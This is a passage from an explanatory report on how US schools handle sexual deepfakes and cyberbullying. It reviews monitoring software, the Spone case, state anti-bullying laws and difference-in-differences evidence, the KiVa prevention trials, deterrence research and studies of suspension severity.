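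A cautious school could take the phone, call the boy's parents and ask the police to seek a warrant. If staff come across a sexual image of a child, they should write down what they saw and tell the police. They should not copy the image or send it to a colleague, because the copy might be illegal.

### Monitoring accounts outside school

Some districts pay for software that scans students' school accounts, including when students use them at home, to find trouble before anyone reports it. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that one such system, Gaggle, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and over 200 were false alarms about homework. The software also wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity, and the school called the students in to explain. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old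 girl over an offensive joke she had made in a software-monitored chat.

Monitoring students' personal accounts reaches further into their lives. Schools in Huntsville, Alabama, once ran a programme that investigated students' social media, and they expelled 14 students after such investigations in the 2013–14 school year. Twelve of the 14 were Black, while about 40 percent of the district's students were Black.

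Sexual deepfakes are a weak argument for more monitoring. Software that scans school accounts does not cover what a boy sends from his own Snapchat account, and software that detects nudity cannot determine whether a person consented to a picture. In Lafourche, the girls had told the school about the images by about 7 a.m., so a failure to detect them was not the problem.

### The Spone case

Officials can also be wrong about whether AI was involved. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, charged Raffaella Spone with harassing girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad through anonymous messages. They alleged she had altered pictures and video to make the girls appear naked, drinking or vaping. One of the girls had said a video of her vaping was fake, and police called it a deepfake. News outlets around the world covered the story, and Spone became known as the "deepfake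 mom".

Specialists who saw the vaping video doubted that it was a deepfake. Vapour drifting across a moving face would have been hard to fake convincingly with the tools of the time, and police had no forensic analysis to support their claim. In May 2021 prosecutors acknowledged that they could not prove the video was fake and stopped relying on the allegation. They continued with the harassment case, and in 2022 a jury convicted Spone over the messages.

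A girl shown vaping has a good reason to say that the video is fake, and somebody really was sending hostile anonymous messages. Police seem to have concluded that the video was fake because they suspected the sender, although a person can harass someone with genuine footage. A school could make the same mistake when a student caught drinking on camera blames AI. Fakes are much better now than in 2021, so looking closely at a video is an even less reliable way to tell whether it is real.

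First impressions of who is responsible can be wrong too. In July 2026, deputies in Livingston Parish, also in Louisiana, arrested a woman in an extortion case involving AI nudes after first treating her as a victim, according to WBRZ's *Woman arrested for AI nude photos, extortion* (2026). The arrest does not establish her guilt, and she may still prove to be a victim.

A school can often respond to a sexual image without deciding whether AI made it. A girl whose classmates are passing round a nude picture of her needs help whether it is genuine or fake. The school should describe what a student who shared it did, such as showing it on the bus, and call the picture a deepfake only if there is evidence that it is one.

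### Protecting students before anyone has proof

This caution harms victims, because a hearing, a warrant or a forensic examination takes time, and an image can spread through a year group in a morning. Webre said that gathering digital evidence can take weeks or months. If a school does nothing until it has seen the picture, a boy who uses a disappearing-message app can delay action indefinitely.

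This is a strong argument for protecting students early, but a much weaker one for punishing them early. A school can change a seating plan before it knows who did it, but needs to know before it suspends anyone.

On 26 August the school could have put the accused boy at the front of the bus, sent him home another way or asked a member of staff to ride along. In the following days it could have moved one of the students to a different class or lunch period. The school should not automatically move the student who complained, since that can feel like a punishment for speaking up. But the accused student may be innocent, so the change should be short and stay off his disciplinary record. If it keeps him out of lessons altogether, it is a suspension in practice and he should have the hearing that *Goss* requires.

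Calling parents takes even less effort. The school should tell the parents of every girl it believes is affected, and explain that it is still checking, so that the parents don't dismiss the report as gossip. It should also let a distressed child phone home unless there is reason to think home is unsafe. If the girl's father had known at 2 o'clock how her day had gone, he could have picked her up.

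A school can also help a family get an image taken down. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, runs a free service called Take It Down for sexual images of people under 18, including AI-made ones. It creates a digital fingerprint of the file on the user's device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to look for copies, so the family doesn't have to upload the picture. But a family needs the file to use the service, and the Lafourche girls had never seen the images. They could only have reported the accounts to Snapchat or TikTok, and the school could have helped them note usernames and times. Police can ask a platform to preserve any records it still has while they apply for a warrant.

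The girl also needed an adult to check on her between her two visits to the counsellor, and Title IX can require a school to provide that kind of support. Stopping the teasing would have been harder. Teachers can deal with remarks they overhear about a girl's body without knowing whether a picture exists, but an announcement to the whole school could lead more students to look for the picture.

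## What US state anti-bullying laws did to cyberbullying

State anti-bullying laws allow a rough test of whether giving schools wider powers would make cyberbullying rarer. Every US state has such a law, but states adopted them over fifteen years, from Georgia in 2000 to Montana in 2015, according to *The impact of anti-bullying laws on children's social-behavioral skills*. Researchers can therefore compare students in states that already had a law with students in states that didn't yet have one. They call this a natural experiment because legislators, rather than researchers, decided which students got the law and when.

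### What the laws require

The first state anti-bullying laws followed the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, which many people linked to bullying. Several widely reported suicides of schoolchildren later kept up the pressure for legislation, according to *Analysis of State Bullying Laws and Policies* (Stuart-Cassel, Bell and Springer, 2011), a review for the US Department of Education. In 2006, South Carolina became the first state to cover electronic bullying (Dasgupta, *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws*, 2016). By 2017, 90 percent of states had amended their laws, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *New research captures 18 years US anti-bullying legislation* (2024).

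A typical law requires school districts to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Some laws only recommend what the policy should contain, while stricter ones require schools to keep written records of complaints, investigate promptly, set graduated penalties and train staff. Sabia and Bass (2015), in *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?*, cite Connecticut's law as a demanding one. It requires schools to meet with the parents of both the bully and the victim and to report every verified incident to the state each year.

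The Education Department's reviewers scored 16 components of each law from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 32 points. Washington's law earned 30, Texas's 5 and Minnesota's 3. This wide variation between states is the main difficulty in working out what the laws achieved.

### How many laws reach a student at home

In 2011, 13 states let schools step in when off-campus behaviour created a hostile environment at school (Shah, 2011, *Bullying Laws*). The Cyberbullying Research Center's table, maintained by Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja, now lists 28 states and the District of Columbia whose laws expressly cover off-campus conduct. It also lists 48 states whose laws cover cyberbullying of some kind, so about 20 states require schools to deal with online abuse without mentioning where the student was at the time.

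These clauses usually apply only when the conduct substantially disrupts learning at school. The center describes the 28 states as having merely written into statute a standard that federal case law already allowed. That description is firmer than anything in *Mahanoy*, but it points to a problem in measuring the clauses' effect. Principals can rely on the federal cases even in states without such a clause, and they must still respect the First Amendment in states that have one. A clause may therefore do little more than reassure hesitant officials that they can act on posts made outside school.

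Laws also contain a broader provision, called a statement of scope, that sets out where the anti-bullying rules apply. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services defined it as covering the campus, school events, school transport and school-owned technology, along with conduct that "otherwise creates a significant disruption to the school environment". The department's model example, an Indiana clause from 2010, applied on school grounds, on the way to and from school, through school equipment, and "off school grounds at a school activity, function, or event". Indiana therefore had a statement of scope in 2010 that did not cover a boy making a fake nude on his own phone in his bedroom. It has since joined the center's 28 states.

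### The 25-state comparison

The best-known study of state anti-bullying laws is *Associations Between Antibullying Policies and Bullying in 25 States*, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2015. Mark Hatzenbuehler of Columbia University and his colleagues compared survey answers from 63,635 students in grades 9 to 12, collected between September 2010 and December 2011, when all 25 states already had a law. About one in five students reported bullying at school and 15.5 percent reported cyberbullying, according to Education Week (2015). The cyberbullying figure ranged from just over 12 percent in Alabama to nearly 20 percent in South Dakota.

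Hatzenbuehler's team tested whether each of the Education Department's 16 components was linked to the amount of bullying. Three stood out: a statement of scope, a description of the prohibited behaviour, and a requirement for districts to develop their own policies. MDedge's *Effective antibullying laws comply DOE guidelines* gives the adjusted odds ratios, which compare the odds of being bullied in states with and without a component after allowing for other differences. For a statement of scope, the ratio was 0.85 for bullying and 0.87 for cyberbullying. For a description of prohibited behaviour, it was 0.83 and 0.92.

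These differences are modest. If 15.5 percent of students experience cyberbullying in states whose laws lack a statement of scope, an odds ratio of 0.87 implies about 13.8 percent in states whose laws include one.

The scope result does not show that giving schools authority off campus reduces cyberbullying, because the study did not test that. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Laws in 25 States Put the Brakes on High School Bullying* explains that a statement of scope describes where schools can intervene, whether only on their own grounds or beyond. The study looked at whether a law included such a statement, so a clause like Indiana's counted even though it left out most of what students do at home. The lower odds could come from clarity about who is responsible as easily as from wider authority.

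The comparison groups were also tiny. Of the 25 states, 23 required districts to have policies and 22 described the banned behaviour, so only two states lacked the first provision and three lacked the second. Students in those states may differ from the rest in ways that no adjustment captures. Since the survey covered a single period, the study cannot show whether bullying fell after a law passed or was already low. Hatzenbuehler himself said that nobody could be certain the laws were the cause, according to the LGBTQ Institute's *Does anti-bullying legislation actually work?* (2015).

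### How difference-in-differences works

Later studies follow states over time and use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change in states that did not. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Share of students reporting cyberbullying (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, which passes a law in between | 18% | 15% | −3 points |
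| State B, which does not | 16% | 14% | −2 points |

Cyberbullying fell by three points after State A passed its law, but it also fell by two points in State B, where the law did not change. The method subtracts the second change from the first, leaving a one-point fall attributed to the law. It works even if the two states start at different levels, which is a major advantage over a single survey.

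With many states and years, researchers estimate the same quantity in an equation:

reported bullying = state effect + year effect + β × law + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. *Law* is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The coefficient of interest is β, the average change associated with having the law.

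The comparison depends on the assumption that, without the law, State A would have followed the same trend as State B. Legislators often act after a local tragedy, when reports of bullying may already be rising, which would violate that assumption. Researchers therefore check whether trends in adopting states had already diverged from those in other states before the laws took effect. They also check whether the law appears to affect people it does not cover, such as adults in their twenties. If it does, something other than the law is probably causing the change.

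*Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying* (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of Georgia students in grades 6 to 12 from 2007 to 2016. It found that reported bullying fell after each of two laws and fell much further after the stricter one, though less so in schools with more pupils on subsidised lunches. Because the study had no comparison state, a national decline over the same years could account for some of the fall.

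### Strict laws and weak ones

Sabia and Bass applied the method to data from 1993 to 2013 from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which high school students across the country fill in every two years. In the 2015 version of their paper (a later version appeared in the *Journal of Population Economics* in 2017), they found almost no effect when they treated all laws alike. Students in states with a typical law were about as likely as before to fight, be threatened with a weapon, or stay home because they felt unsafe. Sabia and Bass could rule out improvements larger than 2.5 to 9.3 percent, depending on the outcome.

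Separating the laws by their Education Department scores changed the results. Laws in the top quarter were associated with a roughly 7 to 8 percent fall in school fighting, and the strictest requirements for school districts with an 8 to 12 percent fall in bullying. About 20 percent of students in the data had been bullied at school, so the fall in bullying amounts to roughly two students in every hundred.

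Sabia and Bass also looked separately at five requirements: written records and reporting, investigations, consequences, staff training with public reporting, and legal definitions. Only strict rules on records and reporting stood out. Where states had them, 13 percent fewer students fought at school and 25 percent fewer faced weapon threats. Rules on consequences had no clear effect of their own. They had expected records and easy reporting to deter bullies by making them more likely to be caught, and the result fits the idea that certainty of punishment matters more than severity.

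This only weakly supports the idea, though, because states tended to adopt several strict requirements together. Of the eight states with strict rules on records and reporting, seven also had at least two of the other strict requirements. Sabia and Bass calculate that controlling for the other requirements removes about half of the variation they need to judge any one of them.

The Education Department also gave higher scores to laws that extended schools' jurisdiction beyond their premises, so a "strict" law in this study is more likely to have an off-campus clause. Sabia and Bass name five states that enforced four or more of the strict requirements: Connecticut, Michigan, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Vermont. By Dasgupta's dates, all of them except Michigan adopted an off-campus provision in 2010 or 2011. If bullying later fell in Vermont, for example, the off-campus clause, the paperwork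 and the training could each have contributed.

Another difficulty is that the survey question Sabia and Bass used covered only bullying "on school property". They recognised that a law could push bullying elsewhere, so they also looked at fights in any location. Total fighting seemed to fall slightly in states with the strictest laws, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They had no similar check for taunts that moved from the corridor to a group chat, which would have appeared in their main measure as a fall in bullying.

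### The same survey, the opposite result

Dasgupta used the same survey for 2001 to 2013 but examined laws that specifically covered cyberbullying. In his fullest model, such a law raised the share of students reporting bullying at school by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.5 points. Students also became more likely to report weapon threats and to stay home out of fear.

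Sabia and Bass, by contrast, associate the average anti-bullying law with a 3.5 to 4.5 percent fall in the share giving the same answer, or a little under one percentage point. Both studies had only three rounds of data on the bullying question, from 2009, 2011 and 2013.

Part of the explanation is that Dasgupta measured the added effect of covering cyberbullying in an anti-bullying law. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much. His simplest model gives a rise of only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The large rise appears when he lets each state follow its own straight-line trend. Sabia and Bass left such trends out of their main bullying estimates because, with three data points per state, the trends use up most of the information. Dasgupta's result depends too heavily on this one modelling decision to be a good basis for claiming that the laws either worked or backfired.

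Dasgupta thought the rise came from students' willingness to speak up, since a law prompts assemblies, posters and reporting forms that teach them to recognise bullying. More reporting could make an effective law look useless. Suppose the true share of students who experience cyberbullying falls from 20 to 17 percent after a law, while the share of victims who admit it on a survey rises from 75 to 90 percent. The survey figure would rise from 15 to 15.3 percent, even though three fewer students in every hundred were being cyberbullied.

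He tried to test this explanation by looking at outcomes that should get worse if bullying were really increasing. Students' grades improved slightly after the laws, and reports of sadness and suicidal thoughts did not rise. Both results are consistent with better reporting, although grades could have improved for many reasons.

Dasgupta also looked at cyberbullying directly, comparing eight states and the District of Columbia, which adopted laws between the 2011 and 2013 surveys, with Alaska and Montana, which did not. Reports of electronic bullying rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the adopting group. Dasgupta advises caution about this result. Alaska and Montana are thinly populated, and they are a weak guide to what would have happened in Texas and Ohio without the laws.

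Marshall, Klein and colleagues raise the same worry about reporting in their August 2026 review, *The impact of online toxicity on the school ecosystem*. They call evaluations of anti-bullying laws sparse. They summarise one of these, Nikolaou's *Do anti-bullying policies deter in-school bullying victimization?* (2017), as finding modest falls in bullying at school, mainly among younger students. High school students make most of the sexual deepfakes described in the cases so far, so an effect concentrated among younger students would be less encouraging than the average suggests.

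### What happened to suicidal behaviour

*Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers* (Rees, Sabia and Kumpas, 2022) used difference-in-differences and found that state laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts. On these survey measures, girls and students who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning benefited most. The laws were also associated with a 13 to 16 percent lower suicide rate among girls aged 14 to 18, depending on the estimate. This is a valuable check on the survey results because deaths do not depend on how students answer a questionnaire. Event studies, which track outcomes year by year around each law, and tests on groups the laws should not affect both supported a causal interpretation.

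This is the most encouraging finding about the laws, and the reporting problem cannot explain the fall in deaths. But youth suicide is rare and has many causes, so an unrelated change in a few states, such as better access to counselling, could change the rate. The study also covers anti-bullying laws as a whole, so girls may have been safer because teachers began to take their complaints seriously, regardless of what happened online.

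Later work by some of the same researchers has had mixed results. Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia (2024), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality*, studied overweight and obese students, who face more bullying than their classmates. Suicide attempts in this group fell by up to 19 percent, according to UMass Amherst. Muratori and Sabia (2020), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors*, found little evidence that the laws changed risky health behaviour. Perhaps the laws helped students at high risk of bullying but had little effect on teenagers in general. It is also possible that when researchers test many groups and outcomes, striking results get more attention than null results.

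Nikolaou's other 2017 paper, *Does cyberbullying impact youth suicidal behaviors?*, addresses a different question: how much harm cyberbullying does. Comparing victims with other students would be misleading, because depression may make a student more likely both to be bullied and to consider suicide. Nikolaou therefore used changes in cyberbullying caused by the timing of state cyberbullying laws, which was unrelated to any student's state of mind. He estimated that cyberbullying raises the chance of suicidal thoughts by 14.5 percentage points and of a suicide attempt by 8.7 points.

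If those figures are right, even a small fall in cyberbullying would do a lot of good. But they depend on the assumption that the laws affected suicidal behaviour only through cyberbullying. That is hard to accept, because the same laws often introduced staff training, parent meetings and rules about face-to-face bullying. He may have attributed some of the benefit of those measures to reduced cyberbullying, and so overestimated the harm cyberbullying does.

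### The off-campus clause on its own

Two studies have tried to separate the effect of off-campus clauses from that of the rest of the law. In the earlier one, Dasgupta found no significant effect on reports of fights, threats or bullying at school. For bullying, he estimated a fall of 0.2 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about three points to a rise of nearly three, so the clause could have been quite helpful or quite harmful without the test detecting it. He did not test the clause's effect on cyberbullying, the outcome it was most likely to change.

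His findings are also fragile because at most eight states and the District of Columbia had a clause in force early enough to affect his data. In those places, the share of students reporting mostly As and Bs dropped by 5.6 percentage points. Nobody has a good explanation for why letting a principal deal with weekend bullying would lower grades that much, so something else was probably changing in the same few states.

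The better test is *The Impact of Cyberbullying Laws on Student Cyberbullying By Sexual Minority Status* (Baidoo, Alvarez and Hawkins, 2026), which measured cyberbullying itself, using answers from 911,086 high school students in 44 states between 2011 and 2021. It classed a state's law as "strong" if it covered both cyberbullying and off-campus conduct, and "moderate" if it covered only cyberbullying. By 2021, 25 of the states had strong laws, 17 had moderate ones and two had neither provision.

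Compared with having neither kind of law, a moderate law lowered the share of students reporting cyberbullying by about one percentage point (95 percent interval zero to two), and a strong law by about two points (zero to three). The off-campus clause is the difference between the two kinds of law, so by these estimates it lowered the share by about one more point. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the extra reduction could well be zero.

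The difference was much larger among sexual minority students, who were 10 percentage points less likely to report cyberbullying in states with strong laws (interval 6 to 15). Moderate laws made no difference to them, and neither kind of law measurably benefited other students. If sexual minority students make up about a fifth of the sample, a 10-point fall among them would account for the whole two-point average fall.

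This is the strongest evidence so far that authority over off-campus conduct helps anyone. Rees and colleagues also found larger effects among lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning students. A plausible reason is that schools may have been readiest to dismiss abuse of these students as "off campus" until a statute covered it.

Ten points is still a surprisingly large effect for a clause that mostly restates federal case law. States that passed strong laws may also have been places where attitudes to gay students were improving faster, which would lower cyberbullying even without the clause. Baidoo and colleagues found no different trends when they added other provisions that earlier research had linked to less bullying, or when they dropped the pandemic years, but neither check rules out a change in attitudes as an explanation.

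No study records where the bully was and whether the school then used its power, which are the facts that would settle the matter. Surveys ask about the victim's experience but usually not about where the bullying took place. Iowa's youth survey, described in *Evaluation of Iowa's anti-bullying law*, asked students how often somebody had bullied them "at school" and listed cyberbullying as one of the ways. A student who got abusive messages at home from a classmate had to guess whether that counted. Researchers also rarely know whether principals in states with a clause discipline more students for what they do at home, or whether most principals have read the clause.

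### Sexual deepfakes

None of these studies covers sexual deepfakes. Their most recent survey dates from 2021, two years before the cases in Almendralejo and Lancaster. A fall in cyberbullying in 2015 came mostly from students writing fewer cruel messages, or writing them where fewer people saw them. A boy who makes a fake nude out of curiosity and sends it to four friends may not see that as bullying, so he may not think of a rule about bullying.

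A boy who sends one image once may also fall outside the definition of cyberbullying. Dasgupta quotes a common definition, "willful and repeated harm", which does not fit his case well unless the school counts each forwarding as a repetition. Surveys may not count the girl in the picture either, because she cannot report an image she does not know about.

Illinois and Louisiana have already passed laws on deepfakes in schools, and other states will probably follow at different times, creating a new natural experiment. To learn from it, researchers need survey data on fake sexual images from every state, starting before most of the laws take effect. The CDT survey includes a suitable question, but its sample averages about 20 students per state, far too few to compare states.

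## Prevention and punishment tested, from the KiVa trials to studies of suspension

A state law can require schools to deal with bullying but leave open how they should do it. Researchers have tested two common approaches, prevention and punishment, more directly. They have run randomised trials of prevention programmes and compared students who received harsher and milder punishments for similar misconduct.

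### How KiVa works

KiVa, short for *kiusaamista vastaan* ("against bullying"), is a Finnish programme for children aged 7 to 15. It is based on the idea that children often bully to gain status, and that classmates who laugh, join in or watch help them get it. The programme therefore tries mainly to change how bystanders behave.

One part of KiVa is for every pupil. In the version British schools used, teachers gave about twenty 45-minute lessons over a school year, with role-play, videos and group work. Pupils learned to recognise bullying, sympathise with the victim and respond safely. Break-time supervisors wore high-visibility vests, and parents received a guide.

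The other part deals with confirmed cases. Two or three trained staff meet the children involved, follow a script, and see them again a week or two later to check whether things have improved.

This approach seems to suit a boy who makes a sexual deepfake and sends it to four friends. He probably expects them to find it funny, and he loses much of his reward if they tell him to delete it. But he is unlikely to send it to classmates who would object.

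### The trials in Finland and Britain

Karna, Voeten and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of the KiVa Antibullying Program*, randomly assigned 78 Finnish schools, with 8,237 students in grades 4 to 6, to use KiVa or carry on as usual. After nine months, KiVa schools did better on 7 of 11 measures. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020) gives the Finnish trial's odds ratios as 0.68 for being bullied and 0.82 for bullying others. Students' reports about their classmates showed slightly larger effects. This is reassuring because, after a year of anti-bullying lessons, children may know which answers adults want when they are asked about themselves.

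In 2013, Anne Williford and colleagues compared cyberbullying among 9,914 students in KiVa schools and 8,498 in other schools, in grades 4 to 9. Students in KiVa schools reported being cyberbullied less often, according to a summary in *Impact of Cyberprogram 2.0 on Different Types of School Violence and Aggressiveness*. They were also less likely to have cyberbullied others, according to *KiVa Antibullying Program*, an entry in Blueprints, a registry that rates programmes for young people. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent harm outside school, because classroom lessons appear to have changed what children did online.

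The Finnish evidence has some weaknesses. Blueprints reviewed seven studies of KiVa and found that only two met its standards, both run by the programme's developer. Students in KiVa schools at first showed more empathy and defended victims more often, but both differences had disappeared by the last round of questions, according to *Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions*. The trials also took place between 2007 and 2009, when few children had smartphones.

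Results from other countries vary. In the Netherlands, *A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* (Huitsing, Lodder and colleagues, 2020) found clear benefits across 98 schools, but only after two years. The Welsh trial found no effect, though with 22 schools it could easily have missed a modest one.

Bowes, Babu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa) in UK primary schools*, with 118 schools and 11,111 pupils, mostly aged 7 to 10. They counted children as bullied if they were bullied at least two or three times a month. Over a year, the share of pupils bullied fell from 20.3 to 17.7 percent in KiVa schools and from 21.6 to 20.7 percent in the other schools. Adjusted for these different starting points, the odds ratio was 0.87 (95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97).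 KiVa cost about £21 more per pupil than usual practice in its first year and less than £2 more in later years.

Some other results do not fit easily with the programme's theory. Pupils in KiVa schools were no less likely than pupils elsewhere to admit bullying others, and they felt less able to defend a victim. Bowes and colleagues advise caution about the second finding, which other trials have yet to repeat. The pandemic disrupted lessons, and schools that taught more of them saw bigger falls in bullying, so KiVa might work better in a normal year.

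The trial provides little evidence about bullying on phones at home, because its main question was about bullying "at school". Its pupils were also much younger than the boys in Lancaster. In Finland, KiVa has had its largest effects in grades 1 to 6, so a secondary school should expect less from it than these figures suggest.

### What the effects mean per 100 students

Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the table below applies three estimates to an imaginary group of 100 students, 20 of whom would be bullied without a programme. The pooled estimate comes from *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies of programmes that, like KiVa, target bystanders.

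| Estimate | Published effect | Bullied without a programme | Bullied with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish KiVa trial | Odds ratio 0.68 | 20 | About 15 |
| British KiVa trial | Odds ratio 0.87 | 20 | About 18 |
| Pooled bystander programmes | Risk ratio 0.63 | 20 | About 13 |

The pooled estimate shows the largest effect but is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.99, so the number of victims per hundred students could fall to 8 or barely change. The British trial gives a narrower range of roughly 16 to 19 or 20. A school adopting such a programme today should probably expect to prevent about two students in every hundred from being bullied, which is good value for the price.

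These figures cover traditional bullying. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on how many students cyberbullied others, and rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. But two reviews of programmes aimed specifically at cyberbullying found small average reductions: Gaffney and colleagues' *Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?* (2019) and Polanin and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (2022).

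Prevention in the classroom might also push some abuse online. Williford and her colleagues surveyed students who had taken part in KiVa and found that cyberbullying may rise where a class sees its teacher as good at controlling bullying, according to the University of Kansas' *Researchers examine prevalence, challenges of cyberbullying* (2013). Perhaps students who expect the teacher to catch them in class bully by phone instead. The finding is only a correlation, and it is somewhat at odds with the lower cyberbullying in KiVa schools overall.

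### Whether students expect punishment

Some schools rely on the threat of punishment instead. The best-known research on deterrence concerns adult crime. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) reviews that research and finds much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the sentence does.

The adults in those studies risked arrest and prison, while a fifteen-year-old risks a suspension and an angry parent. Teenagers also tend to act more on impulse and care more about what their friends think, which could weaken any threat. But a school can respond within days, while a criminal court may take a year. We can reasonably expect certainty to matter more than severity for teenagers too, but we can't estimate the size of either effect from research on adults.

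For *Deterring Teen Bullying*, Patchin and Hinduja (2018) asked about 1,000 students at two middle schools whether they expected to be punished for bullying. In a lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, Patchin reported that 77 percent expected their school to punish them, but only about 30 percent expected the police to. Students who expected their school or parents to punish them did less bullying and cyberbullying. Those who expected the police to punish them also did slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

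Patchin concluded that a new criminal law would not deter teenagers. The survey is too small to prove that, since a weak effect in two schools can easily look like none. It also can't show that fear of punishment by the school caused the better behaviour. The bullying could instead have shaped what students expected, because a student who has bullied classmates for a year without getting into trouble will reasonably think punishment unlikely. *Social Influences on Cyberbullying Behaviors Among Middle and High School Students* (Hinduja and Patchin, 2013), based on an earlier and larger survey of about 4,400 students, also linked cyberbullying to whether students expected adults to punish it. It found a link to what students' friends did as well, which fits KiVa's emphasis on bystanders.

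In the same lecture Patchin argued that disappointing an adult can deter a teenager more than a formal penalty. As a boy he was caught speeding on an all-terrain vehicle by a policeman who had been his hockey coach. He felt terrible about letting the coach down and drove slowly from then on. One anecdote proves little, but it may explain why parents and teachers mattered more than police in his survey.

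### Harsher suspensions in New York City

Exclusionary discipline means suspension, expulsion or transfer that removes a student from ordinary classes. Students who receive it usually do worse afterwards, but they were often in difficulty already. In *An Empirical Examination of the Effects of Suspension and Suspension Severity* (2021), LiCalsi, Osher and Bailey of the American Institutes for Research tried to separate the effects of the punishment from those of the trouble that led to it. They used ten years of New York City records, ending in 2018, to compare students involved in similar incidents who received different penalties.

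They first estimated each student's chance of getting the harsher penalty from about 80 facts, including the type of incident, previous misconduct, attendance, grades and the school's climate. They then gave more weight to leniently treated students who resembled those treated harshly. A leniently treated student with an 80 percent chance of the harsher penalty counted as four students, while one with a 20 percent chance counted as a quarter of one. After weighting, the two groups were similar on nearly everything in the records except the punishment.

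Middle-school students suspended out of school had more reported incidents in each of the next four years than those suspended to a supervised room at school. They also spent 3.5 more days suspended in the following year. High-school students had about the same number of incidents after either penalty, but those suspended out of school missed at least one class on six to eight more days in each of the next three years.

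Long suspensions did the most damage. Students in grades 11 and 12 who were suspended for 21 days or more were over 7 percentage points less likely to graduate on time than those suspended for 6 to 20 days. The Lafourche girl's 89-day expulsion was more than four times that 21-day threshold.

This method's main weakness is that it can balance only what the records contain. Two fights may carry the same code although one was far more vicious, and a principal may suspend the boy who shows no remorse. Such students might have done worse anyway, which would make harsh punishment look more harmful than it is. LiCalsi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but their results would have to be badly wrong for longer suspensions to be improving behaviour.

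A policy change in the same city points in a similar direction. In 2012 New York stopped suspending middle-school students for non-violent disorder. *Discipline Reform, School Culture, and Student Achievement* (Craig and Martin, 2021) reports that maths scores then rose by 0.05 standard deviations more in the schools most affected than in others. The gain is small, but it counts against the fear that milder discipline would ruin lessons for everyone else.

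### Strict schools and later arrests

Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming (2024), in *The School-to-Prison Pipeline*, used a change in school boundaries to study how attending a strict school affected students as adults. After judges ended racial busing in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, the district redrew its boundaries in the summer of 2002, and about half of all students changed schools. Children from the same neighbourhood who had attended the same school could now end up at different ones, some of which suspended students much more readily.

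*Proving the School-to-Prison Pipeline*, the researchers' own account in Education Next, covers 26,246 middle-school students. It measures each school's strictness by how often the school had suspended students before the change, allowing for differences in its intake. About 19 percent of the students were arrested between the ages of 16 and 21. Attending a school one standard deviation stricter than average raised that share by 3.2 percentage points, the share jailed by 2.5 points and the share who dropped out of high school by 1.7 points. The extra arrests involved drugs, fraud, burglary and arson, but not serious violence.

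This is strong evidence against running a school strictly, because families had little say in where the new boundaries fell. It is weaker evidence about any particular suspension, because a stricter school raised a student's chance of being suspended in a given year by only 1.7 percentage points, less than the rise in arrests. Suspensions adding up over three years of middle school could account for some of that gap, but strict schools may also have treated students more harshly in ways the suspension figures didn't capture. The researchers checked whether teacher turnover or weaker teaching could explain the arrests, but only strictness predicted them.

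White boys at stricter schools scored slightly higher in maths and reading, perhaps because disruptive classmates were absent more often. But their chance of arrest rose by 4.9 percentage points, close to the 5.4-point rise for Black and Hispanic boys.

### Who gets suspended

Black students made up about 30 percent of New York's enrolment but received over 60 percent of suspensions lasting 21 days or more. Black middle-school students were nearly eight times as likely as white ones to receive such a suspension. Across the United States in 2017–18, Black students were more than twice as likely to be suspended as white students, and students with disabilities were more than twice as likely to be suspended as those without.

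LiCalsi and colleagues found that race was a weak predictor of the penalty once they accounted for the incident and the student's record. But the system could still have been unfair. Black students were about twice as likely to be reported in the first place, and comparing students with the same recorded offence would not detect any bias in how staff decided whom to report and what to call the offence.

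Banning suspensions may not end unequal treatment either. In *Disability as Discipline*, Al Khafaji-King (2024) reports that schools classified more Black students and boys as disabled after New York's 2012 reform. The largest increases were in categories that carry more stigma and more often keep children out of ordinary classes. Some of these students may have received help they needed, but others may have been removed from ordinary classes through a disability classification instead of a suspension.

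This kind of bias could easily affect how schools handle sexual deepfakes. When staff have only a rumour and a few names, they may be quicker to believe the accusation against a boy who is already in trouble.

### The case for firm sanctions

Supporters of firm discipline argue that reformers focus too much on the student being punished. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more attention paid to well-behaved classmates, who have to live with any disorder that follows from fewer suspensions. LiCalsi and colleagues tested whether harsher penalties benefit classmates and found no improvement in attendance or grades in the offender's year group, or in students' or teachers' ratings of the school.

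But averages for a whole year group could easily miss a large benefit to one victim. Suppose a girl would miss 20 days of school to avoid the boy who made a fake nude of her, but attends on those days because he is suspended. In a year group of 200, that lowers average absence by only a tenth of a day. None of the New York results cover how victims fared, which is probably their most important omission for harassment cases. The most common serious incidents in the data were fights, threats and weapons, after which the two sides may not need to be kept apart for long.

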